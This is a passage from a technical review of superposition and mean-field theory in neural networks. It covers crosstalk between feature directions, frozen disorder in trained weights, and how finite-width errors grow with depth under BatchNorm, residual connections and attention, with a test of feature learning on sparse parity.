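$$\sum_{j\neq i} f_j\, w_i\cdot w_j = (1-|w_i|^2)\,f_i .$$

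The mean-field approximation treats crosstalk as independent of a feature's own value, which can fail when features are correlated. For example, if two words always occur together, the network can give both the same direction, with length $1/\sqrt2$. Each readout is then correct, but half of it is crosstalk from the other word, so the crosstalk is exactly proportional to the feature's own value.

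Real text is only approximately low-dimensional, so some harmful crosstalk remains, and the ReLU and a negative bias remove part of it. For example, when the network received "Beatles" or a band member's surname alone, it recovered almost nothing, but in real passages the reconstructions explained more than half of each word's variance. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. In passages about similar subjects that don't contain "Beatles", the other words also raise its readout, and the bias lowers it.

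The twelve months formed a circle, in the order they tend to occur together in the text. A linear decoder could reconstruct them with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas", but if all twelve months appear, as they might in a list of dates, their contributions nearly cancel.

How much a network relies on helpful crosstalk depends on its width and training. At a width of 200, the word directions formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalizes long directions. Filtering with a ReLU needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features, compared with only the width in the ideal linear solution. A single noise level cannot describe all the words in one 800-dimensional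 network, where a linear decoder could explain at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words but another 4,073 words needed the nonlinear decoder.

A trained transformer has overlaps of this kind too. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines features that represent intersections on a map. Their average overlap was 0.073, against 0.020 for random directions. For 61% of the features, the nearest neighbour represented an intersection with the same legal moves. Among pairs with the same legal moves, overlap was 0.29 for the fifth that were closest together on the map and 0.21 for the fifth that were farthest apart. This is one model on one task, but its features clearly overlap more when their meanings are similar.

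Correlations in the data also determine how much of the feature arrangement is left to chance. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small models on each of several kinds of data and compared the overlaps between the same pairs of classes across models. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the correlation between two models' overlaps was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.88 for inputs correlated across all classes. The data therefore fix most of the overlaps when inputs are correlated across all classes, while each training run on uncorrelated inputs produces a largely new set.

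### Errors that repeat

Overlaps stay fixed after training, even when they look random. Physicists distinguish thermal noise, which changes from moment to moment, from quenched (or frozen) disorder, such as impurities in a metal. The impurities may have landed at random, but an electron that passes twice meets them in the same places. Crosstalk belongs to both categories because the set of active features changes with each input while the overlaps are frozen.

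Suppose a layer of width 1,000 has random feature directions and 50 active features. The total crosstalk on feature $i$ has a standard deviation of about 0.26, and the overlap with one particular feature $j$ is typically about 0.03. On a single input, the contribution from $j$ is too small to notice among the other crosstalk. But if we average the reading of $i$ over 10,000 inputs that contain $j$, the random part of the other crosstalk shrinks to about 0.003, while the contribution from $j$ is still 0.03. More data makes this error easier to see but doesn't reduce it. Repeating the same input adds no information, because the overlaps and active features stay the same.

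Someone who knows the weights can also exploit the frozen part of the interference, which they couldn't do with independent noise of the same size. Elhage and colleagues calculated, for each feature in their toy networks, the small change to the input that would disturb its readout most. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

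### Frustration in a denoising network

An informal, preliminary write-up from January 2026 describes sparse denoising experiments on how frozen disorder arises during training. It leaves out most of the underlying theory. The experimenters hoped to publish a formal paper within the year, but none seems to have come out yet.

The network receives a list of $d$ numbers of which two or three are 1 and the rest 0, with a little Gaussian noise added to each. It has to return the clean list. In between is a hidden layer with $h$ units, and when $h$ is smaller than $d$ the features have to share units. Unlike the network of Elhage and colleagues, this one applies its nonlinear function in the hidden layer:

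$$y = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \phi(u) = \tanh(u)^3 .$$

The network has no biases. The unusual function $\phi$ makes the theory easier, but it also suppresses weak signals. An input of 0.1 to a hidden unit gives an output of about 0.001, while an input of 1.5 gives 0.74, so a ratio of 15 becomes more than 700. The experimenters also had to change the loss, because nearly all the correct outputs are 0 and a network that always returns 0 does almost as well as possible under the ordinary squared error.

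Each hidden unit has an incoming weight from every feature and an outgoing weight back to that feature. Plotting the two against each other gives one point for each pair of unit and feature. In a network with more hidden units than features, the points ended training at a handful of values, apart from small numerical errors. In a network with 3,072 features and 1,024 hidden units, the points formed three clusters, with incoming weights near −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The points were scattered within each cluster, although the task treats all features alike and the training data were effectively unlimited.

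The explanation draws on a physical idea called frustration. Suppose three spins sit at the corners of a triangle, each pointing up or down, and each pair has lower energy when its spins point in opposite directions. Two of the spins can be opposite, but the third must then point the same way as one of them. Six of the eight possible states tie for the lowest energy. A large lattice of such triangles has an enormous number of lowest-energy states, most without any visible order.

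In the denoising network, the loss favors perpendicular directions for all 3,072 features, which is impossible in 1,024 dimensions. A simplified mean-field theory predicts that almost any random pattern of weights is then about as good as any other. In such a pattern, each incoming weight is nonzero with a fixed probability $p$, and all the nonzero incoming weights of a hidden unit share one sign. The network settles into one such pattern early in training and afterward only adjusts the weights around it. The experimenters compared trained patterns with random ones, using statistics from random graphs and the loss, and found that the random patterns explained the trained ones well.

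The signs of the weights probably matter less than which weights are zero. Because $\phi(-u) = -\phi(u)$, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit leaves the network's output unchanged. So if each unit has a single sign, the disorder that affects the output is in which weights are zero. Two features share $hp^2$ units on average, but the number varies from pair to pair by about $p\sqrt h$ when $p$ is small. With 1,024 units, this variation is about 3% of the units that each feature uses. Some pairs of features therefore interfere with each other more than other pairs do, and this difference persists as long as the weights stay the same.

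These accidental differences push each weight slightly away from the center of its cluster. Since many of them act on every weight, the theory predicts a Gaussian scatter, for the same reason that crosstalk is Gaussian. But this Gaussian describes variation across the weights of one network rather than across inputs.

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) found a similar pattern of weights. Its reverse-engineered network resembles a random sparse binary code, in which each feature uses a random subset of the neurons. The paper calls the match with earlier theoretical constructions suggestive, not exact. The regular, hand-built matrix of Cowsik and colleagues did as well as trained weights in their model, so the disorder may only mean that a regular pattern gives no advantage in training.

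### Where the theory misses the trained weights

The scatter at 3,072 features did not quite match the theory. The central cluster looked roughly Gaussian, but the two outer ones seemed to divide further into two types of points. The experimenters suspect that the theory misses some subtle structure and that the network is too small, with only three times as many features as hidden units. They did not report results for larger networks that could distinguish between these explanations.

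A more ordinary network departed further from the theory. With the activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and a softmax loss, the weights formed different clusters, and points in one cluster were correlated with points in another. The basic mean-field theory cannot describe this. It treats each unit, or "particle", as an independent draw from one distribution $\rho$. If particles come in linked pairs, we need a distribution $\rho_2$ for the pair:

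$$\prod_{i}\rho(\theta_i) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \prod_{\text{pairs }(i,j)}\rho_2(\theta_i,\theta_j).$$

This is a two-particle mean-field theory. In the denoising network, $\theta$ is a point on the plot with two coordinates, so the clusters of pairs lie in four dimensions. The rest of the network still affects each pair only through an average. But the clusters had layers that the experimenters expect this theory will also fail to capture.

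A GELU network with 768 features and 512 hidden units was harder still to explain. It was only just narrow enough to need superposition, and its weights showed an elaborate, regular structure that the experimenters have no model for. With so little crowding among features, a few structured arrangements may work better than random ones. Real networks could contain similar regularities, which researchers would miss if they assumed randomness.

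### Which features can interfere at all

If crosstalk has structure, it helps to know which features can disturb each other. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, approach this through the matrix

$$F = WW^\top = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top ,$$

which has one row and one column for each dimension of the layer. An eigenspace of $F$ is a set of directions that $F$ stretches by the same factor, its eigenvalue $\lambda$. Different eigenspaces are perpendicular. We can therefore split each feature direction into its parts $P_e w_i$ in the eigenspaces $e$, and only parts in the same eigenspace contribute to an overlap:

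$$w_i\cdot w_j = \sum_e (P_e w_i)\cdot(P_e w_j).$$

Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. If each feature direction has length 1, $F$ stretches the plane by 3/2 and the axis by 2. The two groups therefore lie in separate eigenspaces, and activating "heads" or "tails" does not affect the reading of "rock". Rotating the space or reordering the features does not change this analysis, whereas the groups can be hard to see in a large table of pairwise overlaps.

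The fractions $D_i$ of all features sum to at most $m$. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the sum reaches $m$, every feature lies entirely in one eigenspace, and $D_i = |w_i|^2/\lambda$. They trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and widths from 16 to 512, and the sum was nearly $m$ throughout. The fit was loosest for the sparsest features, some of which spread over many eigenspaces.

The theorem rules out interference between eigenspaces but places weaker limits on interference within one. Fifteen antipodal pairs of unit-length directions in 15 dimensions give an $F$ that stretches every direction by 2. All thirty features then share one eigenspace, although each interferes only with its partner. The evenly spread directions that Guo and colleagues found in wide layers are also close to having a single eigenspace, but there nearly every feature overlaps with the others. The spectrum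 alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Ivanov and colleagues classify the geometry within an eigenspace from the table of overlaps, but they have confirmed the necessary condition, that the fractions add up to $m$, only in toy models.

### Treating groups as the units

One could defend the noise picture by applying it to groups of related features instead of individual features. We would calculate the interference within each group exactly and treat only the influence of other groups as noise, much as two-particle theory does with pairs. This works perfectly for triangles and antipodal pairs, since a triangle of on-or-off features has only eight states and the other groups contribute nothing.

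A theory that treats groups of co-occurring features as its units can also correct the size of the noise. Suppose 50 features of strength 1 are active, in five groups of ten that always occur together. If the directions within a group are perpendicular, the ten add up to a vector with squared length 10, and the crosstalk on an unrelated feature has the same variance as for 50 independent features. If each pair of directions within a group has a dot product of 0.3, the squared length is $10 + 90\times0.3 = 37$, and the variance is 3.7 times as large. The group-based theory would account for this increase, but it would add up five contributions instead of 50, which makes a Gaussian shape less likely.

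Which of these cases applies depends on how training arranges correlated features. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to make these features perpendicular, and placed them close together only when there was too little room. In a larger toy network with two sets of correlated features, features within each set barely overlapped, although the network as a whole was in superposition. This is the best case for the reply, because most of the interference comes from outside a feature's own set.

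Prieto and colleagues' word network is a harder case because its groups have no clear boundaries. "Christmas" is related to "December", which is related to the other months, which are related to words such as "summer". Wherever we cut this chain, we lose correlations that the network uses. Making the groups larger would preserve more of these correlations, but a group of twelve on-or-off features already has 4,096 joint states, and larger groups soon have too many for a mean-field theory to remain simple. The right grouping also changes with width. As Prieto and colleagues widened the layer, the months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

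Some apparent groups of interfering features can instead be explained by a few continuous features. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities. The city vectors formed a map, although no two cities occurred together more often than others, because the network had learned the cities' two coordinates as continuous features. When the researchers kept only the directions that encode these coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions, it fell to 22%. A theory that counted each city as a feature would include a thousand strongly overlapping directions and a lot of crosstalk, even though the network mainly uses two numbers.

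## How do mean-field errors grow with depth and shrink with width?

In a deep network, a mean-field approximation carries its errors from each layer into the next. If it is off by 3% in one layer, the error after a hundred layers may still be about 3%, or it may be ten times as large or worse, depending on whether later layers damp earlier errors, pass them on or amplify them. Theorists have worked this out mainly for networks with random weights, where they can calculate the expected values.

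### The Gram matrix from layer to layer

Suppose that $n$ inputs pass through a fully connected network with $d$ units in every layer. Let $h^{l}$ be the table of values at layer $l$, with one row for each unit and one column for each input, and let $\psi$ stand for the normalization and activation function that the network applies to this table. Then

$$h^{l+1} = W^{l}\,\psi(h^{l}), \qquad G^{l} = \frac{1}{d}\,\psi(h^{l})^\top \psi(h^{l}),$$

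where the entries of $W^{l}$ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/d$. The Gram matrix $G^{l}$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' vectors divided by the width.

This matrix contains the quantities involved in both kinds of interference. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths, and RMSNorm divides by their square roots. If the layers are linear and each input consists of a single feature, the off-diagonal entries are the overlaps that cause crosstalk.

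Given $G^{l}$, each row of $h^{l+1}$ is an independent draw $u_k$ from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $G^{l}$. This is exact at any width because the weights are Gaussian. The next Gram matrix is an average over $d$ such draws, and the mean-field step replaces this average with its expected value:

$$G^{l+1} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\psi(u_k)\,\psi(u_k)^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \bar G^{\,l+1} = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\,\bar G^{\,l})}\!\left[\psi(u)\,\psi(u)^\top\right].$$

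For a single input without normalization, this is the variance recursion of Schoenholz and colleagues, apart from the bias. Since the average has $d$ independent terms, every layer adds an error of order $1/\sqrt d$. *On Bridging the Gap Between Mean Field and Finite Width* (Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach, 2022) studies how these errors build up.

### The ratio of depth to width

Take a network with no activation function and no normalization. The expected Gram matrix is then the same at every layer. If the inputs start at right angles, with $G^0$ equal to the identity matrix, the mean-field prediction is that they stay that way. In a network of finite width, the overlaps and lengths drift. Working out the Gaussian moments gives

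$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G^{l}_{ij})^2\big] = \frac{1}{3}\left[\Big(1+\frac{2}{d}\Big)^{l} - \Big(1-\frac{1}{d}\Big)^{l}\right], \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(G^{l}_{ii}\big) = \Big(1+\frac{2}{d}\Big)^{l} - 1 .$$

When there are far fewer layers than units, these are about $l/d$ and $2l/d$. Joudaki and colleagues instead bound the expected distance between $G^{l}$ and the identity by $\exp(3nl/2d)$. The table compares the errors with this bound for five inputs and a width of 1,000. The overlap, spread and total error are root-mean-square values over random networks, calculated from the formulas above, which do not appear in their paper.

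| Layers | Overlap of two inputs | Spread of an input's squared length | Total error for five inputs | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 4.5% | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 14% | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 47% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 600 | 0.96 | 152% | 5.5 | 90 |

The bound is very loose for deep networks. It also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, whereas in the direct calculation more inputs only multiply the error. But the bound and the directly calculated error both depend almost entirely on the ratio of depth to width, so doubling the width has nearly the same effect as halving the depth. In ten simulated networks of this width, Joudaki and colleagues found that the error grew exponentially with the number of layers.

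After 100 layers, an input's squared length varies ten times more than it would if the units were independent. The units in a layer all depend on the random length of the previous layer's vector, so their squares are correlated, and averaging over more units in the same layer cannot remove the fluctuation they share. The lengths of two perpendicular inputs are almost uncorrelated, so this variation also occurs between inputs to the same network. A width of 1,000 is therefore too small for the normalization factor to self-average at this depth.

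Hanin gives the general version of this result for networks with an activation function. The covariance between the squares of two units grows in proportion to the depth-to-width ratio, which Hanin calls the effective depth. The covariance therefore doesn't vanish if depth and width grow together, so the order of the two limits matters. Even in a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, where the ratio is about 0.008, the linear formulas give a spread of about 12.5% in squared length after 32 layers, compared with 2.2% after one.

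Errors build up much faster when a network uses the same weights at every step. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, derives an exact formula for linear recurrent networks, which multiply a vector by one random matrix again and again. With complex Gaussian weights, the expected squared length after $k$ steps, relative to its starting value, is

$$Q_{d,k} = \frac{d}{(k+1)(k+2)}\left[\prod_{j=0}^{k+1}\Big(1+\frac{j}{d}\Big) - \prod_{j=0}^{k+1}\Big(1-\frac{j}{d}\Big)\right].$$

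Infinite-width theory gives a value of 1 for every $k$, as does the expectation in a linear network with fresh weights in each layer. At a width of 1,000, the formula gives 1.05 after 32 steps and about 14 after 100, because repeated multiplication reinforces the matrix's dominant directions. The theory thus breaks down at a depth of order $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$. Seleznova found even faster growth in simulations with ReLU. Looped transformers also reuse their weights, but they contain normalization layers, which the formula does not include.

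Extra width only brings a network closer to the mean-field prediction, which may itself be bad for features. The theory can be accurate for a network that loses nearly everything that distinguishes one input from another. Hanin notes that in an infinitely wide random ReLU network, the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1 with depth $l$, and the gap shrinks as $1/l^2$, so the inputs become indistinguishable. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measured this collapse at widths from 128 to 1,024. In every case, the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the representations use, fell to a few percent of the width by layer 128.

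### BatchNorm stops the error from growing

When Joudaki and colleagues added BatchNorm to their linear network, the error stopped growing after a few layers. They measured it for batches of $n = 10$ inputs at several widths $d$, averaging over layers 40 to 600, and it stayed close to $2n/\sqrt d$, which is 0.63 at a width of 1,000 and 0.32 at 4,000. A single layer contributes an error of about $n/\sqrt d$, so the error after hundreds of layers is only about twice the error from one.

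The reason is that BatchNorm pulls the Gram matrix back toward a fixed point $G_*$, a matrix that the mean-field recursion leaves unchanged. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) calculates how strong this pull is. With ReLU, each layer shrinks a small deviation in the similarities between examples to at most 73% of its previous size. Deviations in the examples' lengths also shrink, but more slowly for larger batches.

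A simple model shows why such a pull limits the total error. Suppose each layer multiplies the old error by $\lambda$ and adds an independent new error of size $\varepsilon$. The total then settles at $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, which is about $1.5\,\varepsilon$ for $\lambda = 0.73$. Without normalization, the linear network has $\lambda = 1$, and the total never settles. (This model is an illustration and is not from either paper.)

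Joudaki and colleagues also prove a theorem for common activation functions, including ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. Up to constants and a logarithm, the relative error in the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix is

$$e^{-\alpha l/2} + \frac{n}{\sqrt{\alpha d}} .$$

The first term fades with depth, and the second depends on the width and the batch size. The proof assumes geometric ergodicity, which means that the probability distribution of the hidden representations approaches the same limit for every input, and that the distance to this limit shrinks by at least a factor of $1-\alpha$ in every layer. Joudaki and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that BatchNorm networks have this property. They suggest verifying Doeblin's condition, which roughly requires that the random weights can turn any representation into any other. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) verifies this condition for a random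 process in deep leaky-ReLU networks, but that does not settle the case of BatchNorm.

If $\alpha$ became smaller in wider networks, the second term would shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt d$, and the theorem would be weaker than it looks. The theorem also requires the width to be larger than roughly the square of the batch size, so a batch of 64 examples needs more than 4,096 units if the constant is about 1. The simulations are better evidence than the theorem at the sizes people use, though they cover only random weights.

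This result shows that a shared statistic can stabilize the aggregate even though it makes the individual values depend on each other, so coupling doesn't always make a mean-field description worse. BatchNorm couples the examples in a batch, but it also makes the Gram matrix, which summarizes the whole batch, more predictable. RMSNorm is a clearer case, since the division that couples the units also fixes the vector's length exactly.

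Attention shows that not every shared quantity has this effect. All the output units of a head use the same softmax weights, which depend on a few dot products. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) finds that these dot products stay random even at infinite width when divided by the square root of the width, as is standard, but shrink to zero when divided by the width itself. *Neural Network Quantum Field Theory from Transformer Architectures* (2026) shows that sharing random weights also keeps the output of a single random head from becoming Gaussian, however wide the head is. Adding more heads brings the combined output closer to Gaussian, because each head has its own weights.

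### Stable representations, exploding gradients

The stability that BatchNorm gives the representations has a price in the other direction. Training needs gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes and which the network computes from the last layer back to the first. Yang and colleagues prove, in the infinite-width limit, that BatchNorm makes these gradients grow exponentially with depth in random networks without residual connections. For a batch of $B$ examples and linear activations, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of

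$$\frac{B-2}{B-3}$$

per layer. This is the slowest growth that any activation function allows. For ReLU, the factor falls toward $\pi/(\pi-1) \approx 1.467$ as the batch gets larger. Over 50 layers, a factor of 1.467 multiplies the squared length by about 200 million and the length by about 14,000. Simulations with 200 networks of width 1,000 agreed with the theory.

The pull toward $G_*$ also explains why gradients explode. Meterez, Joudaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, describe a batch that contains the same example twice. The two copies remain identical at every depth because every layer treats them alike. But if we change one copy very slightly, BatchNorm gradually drives the two apart until they are nearly perpendicular. A tiny change in the input then causes a large change in the output, so the gradient, which measures this sensitivity, is large.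 Yang and colleagues saw the same effect with two batches of 64 points that differed in only one point. The batches started out almost perfectly correlated and became less alike with each layer.

A mean-field theory can predict the Gram matrix well even in a network where one feature's small effect on another grows with every layer. The matrix summarizes how the examples in a batch are arranged, and that arrangement can stay nearly the same even when individual examples move a long way.

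Meterez and colleagues constructed a BatchNorm network that avoids the gradient explosion. It has linear activations and random orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths and angles. The batch has as many examples as the layer has units, and the BatchNorm does not subtract the mean. If no example in the batch is a linear combination of the others, the representations become exactly perpendicular in the limit of infinite depth, whereas with Gaussian weights some error always remains. They prove that the expected logarithm of the gradient's length is at most of order $d^5$ at any depth, where $d$ is the width. This bound is too large to be useful numerically, since $d^5$ is ten billion at a width of 100, but it rules out unlimited growth with depth. In experiments, they also avoided the explosion with some nonlinear activations by reshaping them to be closer to linear, but they have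 no proof for this case.

Training reduces the problem in ordinary BatchNorm networks. Yang and colleagues found that a single step of gradient descent made the gradients much more even across layers, unless the initial gradients were so large that the computation failed. Properties of a random network can therefore disappear almost as soon as training begins.

### LayerNorm, residual connections and attention

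The results on BatchNorm concern random, fully connected networks, whereas language models have trained weights, residual connections, attention, and LayerNorm or RMSNorm.

RMSNorm keeps the lengths of activation vectors from drifting with depth, but not the angles between them, so it does not stabilize the Gram matrix as BatchNorm does. Apart from the learned gains, it only rescales each input's vector, and later linear layers and ReLUs pass the scale factor on unchanged. In a random linear or ReLU network without biases or residual connections, the angles between inputs are therefore the same with RMSNorm as without it. After 100 linear layers of width 1,000, two inputs that started at right angles typically have a cosine of about 0.3 or −0.3 in either case.

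*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that LayerNorm preserves the affine rank of a set of token vectors, which is the number of independent directions in which they differ. LayerNorm can still make nearly identical vectors more different, because rank does not measure the size of a difference. In the experiments of *Transforming Rank*, normalizing the output of each branch and subtracting the mean prevented the collapse of ReLU networks, but normalizing the input of the branch, as Pre-Norm does, did not.

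Residual connections change how errors accumulate. Without them, the next layer's random values depend on the previous layer only through its Gram matrix. A residual layer adds a small change to each unit's old value, so the distribution of the individual values also matters. *Collective Kernel EFT for Pre-activation ResNets* (Kawase and Ota, 2026) calculates the finite-width corrections for random residual networks of width $d$ without normalization. The average Gram matrix shifts by an amount of order $1/d$, and its entries fluctuate by about $1/\sqrt d$ between networks. A theory that tracks only the Gram matrix predicted the main part of its average well, but not the size of the fluctuations. For a single input and the tanh activation, tracking further statistics of the units reduced the error in the predicted variance at the last layer by 85 to 93%.

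Depth can even make a mean-field approximation better if each layer changes the residual stream only slightly. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, considers $L$ blocks with $M$ units each:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + \frac{1}{LM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi\big(h^{l-1}, z^{j,l}\big),$$

where $z^{j,l}$ contains the parameters of one unit, which may be a neuron or an attention head. Since $h$ hardly changes from one block to the next, neighbouring blocks act on almost the same vector, and their random deviations average out as if they belonged to one very wide layer. The effective width is $LM$. After a fixed number of training steps, and with a residual stream of fixed width, the error is at most of order

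$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}} .$$

The first part of the error comes from having separate layers instead of a continuous change, and the second comes from random sampling. Chizat trained networks with only one hidden unit per block, and they still approached their limit as depth increased. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) cites a rate of the same form for transformers. It improves on an earlier rate in which depth did not reduce the sampling error.

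These rates hold the width of the residual stream fixed, while real models widen it too. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let its width $D$ grow as well and obtain

$$\frac{1}{L} + \sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt D}$$

for the hidden vectors of a trained residual network with MLP blocks. With 32 blocks, $D = 4{,}096$ and $M$ three and a half times as large, the terms are 0.03, 0.09 and 0.016, leaving out unknown constants. Widening the network in proportion does not change the largest term, because $D/M$ stays the same. Only more blocks, or a larger ratio of $M$ to $D$, would reduce it. With the best shape for a given number of parameters $P$, the error falls as $P^{-1/6}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as many parameters.

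Chaintron and colleagues measured smaller errors in the network's outputs and conjecture that the middle term of the output error is $D/(LM)$, without the square root, which would be 0.009 in the example. *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets* (2026) analyzes this difference with proofs. The difference matters for interpretability because a mean-field theory could predict a model's outputs more accurately than it predicts the internal vectors in which researchers look for features.

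*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) finds that the error from finite width in these networks stays close to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ throughout training, while the error from finite depth falls roughly as $1/L$ after the first few steps. The guarantee of Chaintron and colleagues is much weaker for long training runs because its constants grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples. The tests of the rate used ten examples and fifteen steps. The formal extension to transformers requires the query and key vectors to stay bounded, and the analysis leaves out LayerNorm.

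Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models*, do include normalization, together with residual connections and attention, but only before training. Their attention weights are the same in every layer, while each layer has a fresh random MLP with $m$ hidden units. After every attention or MLP step, the model projects each token's vector back to length 1. They prove that the mean squared distance from the limiting process is at most

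$$C\left(\frac{\log L}{L} + \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

where $C$ depends on the number of tokens. The error therefore shrinks with both depth and width, and the order of the two limits does not matter. For this, the attention contributions must scale as $1/L$ and the MLP contributions as $1/\sqrt L$.

This model normalizes the residual stream itself, whereas Pre-Norm normalizes only the copy that goes into each block and lets the stream grow. The width of the residual stream is fixed and does not appear in the rate. The theorem thus covers errors from the random MLPs but does not estimate how much a Pre-Norm model's normalization factor varies between inputs. Agazzi and colleagues also show that the random MLPs can pull the tokens of a sequence together, because all the tokens pass through the same MLPs. If this effect is strong enough compared with attention, the tokens form clusters and lose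 much of what distinguished them, even though the mean-field description remains accurate.

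## Does mean-field theory predict which features a network learns?

Random weights contain no learned features, so we cannot use a theory of random networks to predict which features training will produce. We can try to predict them with a mean-field theory of training. In a network with one hidden layer, every neuron adds a contribution to the output, and training adjusts each neuron according to the error that remains in the total. The other neurons therefore affect a given neuron only through their sum, which the mean-field approximation replaces with its average. The solution is self-consistent if neurons drawn from the resulting single-neuron distribution add up to the average we assumed.

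### The equations for one neuron

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, carry this out for networks with $d$ inputs and $N$ hidden neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N^{\gamma}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

In place of ordinary training they use Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and some random noise at every step. The weights never come to rest, but after long enough they wander through a fixed probability distribution, the same one that Bayesian statistics would give for these data. In the exact distribution every neuron interacts with every other. After the mean-field step, a neuron with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$ has its own distribution $p$, with

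$$-\ln p(w,a) = \frac{a^2}{2\sigma_a^2} + \frac{d\,|w|^2}{2\sigma_w^2} + \frac{a^2\,\Sigma(w)}{2\kappa^2N^{2\gamma}} - \frac{a}{\kappa^2N^{\gamma}}\Big(J_y(w)-\sum_A m_A J_A(w)\Big)$$

up to a constant, and

$$m_A = N^{1-\gamma}\,\big\langle a\,J_A(w)\big\rangle_p .$$

The first two terms are the weight decay. Without data, they would give $a$ variance $\sigma_a^2$ and each input weight variance $\sigma_w^2/d$. $\kappa$ is the noise strength, and a smaller $\kappa$ increases the data's influence. $\Sigma(w)$ is the neuron's mean squared activation, and the term that contains it discourages large outputs. $J_y(w)$ is the average product of the neuron's activation and the correct answer, so it measures how well the neuron matches the task.

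The background enters through the numbers $m_A$. Any function of the input is a sum of basis functions $\chi_A$. $J_A(w)$ measures how well the neuron matches $\chi_A$, and $m_A$ is the amount of $\chi_A$ in the average output of the whole network. The bracket is therefore the neuron's match with whatever the network has not yet learned. To solve the equations, one guesses the $m_A$, samples neurons from $p$, recalculates the $m_A$ from the sample and repeats until the $m_A$ stop changing.

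The exponent $\gamma$ sets the scale of the output. With the standard choice, $\gamma = 1/2$, the data terms for a single neuron vanish as $N$ grows. This is the kernel limit, in which the theory reduces to kernel ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients. If the target contains an amount $y_A$ of a pattern $\chi_A$ to which the kernel gives strength $\lambda_A$, then

$$m_A = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\kappa^2/\sigma_a^2}\,y_A .$$

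The strengths $\lambda_A$ do not depend on the task, so describing feature learning with this scaling requires applying the theory at finite width.

### A test on sparse parity

Göring and colleagues tested the theory on a task that is hard to learn with fixed features. Each input is a list of 35 numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct answer is the product of the first four. No group of three or fewer numbers carries any information about the answer. There are 52,360 ways to choose four numbers out of 35, and random weights favor none of them.

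The networks had 512 ReLU neurons and $\gamma = 1/2$, and trained for up to 7.5 million steps on between 10 and 10,000 examples at seven noise levels. At $\kappa = 0.005$, the amount of the correct product in the output, $m_S$, stayed near zero for small training sets and then rose abruptly. With 100 examples, no neuron matched the product noticeably. With 1,000, a few matched it strongly, but most still did not.

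The mean-field theory also predicts an abrupt transition, whereas kernel regression predicts none. The transition occurs because a neuron that already matches the target gains more from matching it better. The theory puts the transition in roughly the right place, though the boundary is blurred and somewhat shifted. It is much less accurate after the transition, where the error of the trained networks drops quickly as the training set grows but the predicted error drops slowly.

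### Inputs that reinforce themselves

Göring and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call input feature selection. All neurons receive the same error signal, but some start with slightly larger weights on the four relevant inputs by chance. Those neurons get larger updates, which improve their match to the target and make the next updates larger still. As they improve the output, the shared error shrinks, and weight decay outweighs the updates in neurons that match the target less well. In one trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons ended up strongly matched to the target, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31.

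They blame the failure of the plain theory on its uniformity: it draws all neurons from one distribution and pushes them to align in the same average way. This cannot be the whole explanation, since a single distribution can have a small second peak that holds 2% of the neurons. The term with $\Sigma(w)$ suggests another reason. (The following calculation uses the published equations but is not in the paper.) Take a ReLU neuron that weights the four relevant inputs equally and ignores the rest. Only 1/32 of its mean squared output lies along the correct product, and other neurons have to cancel the remainder. In a trained network they can do so. Independent neurons cannot coordinate, so the theory charges each one for its entire output. If a neuron contributes an amount $c$ to $m_S$, the data terms favor this only as long as

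$$c < \frac{1-m_S}{16}.$$

Once the network has learned 90% of the target, a neuron can usefully contribute no more than about 0.6%, so nine neurons could not account for the output under this rule.

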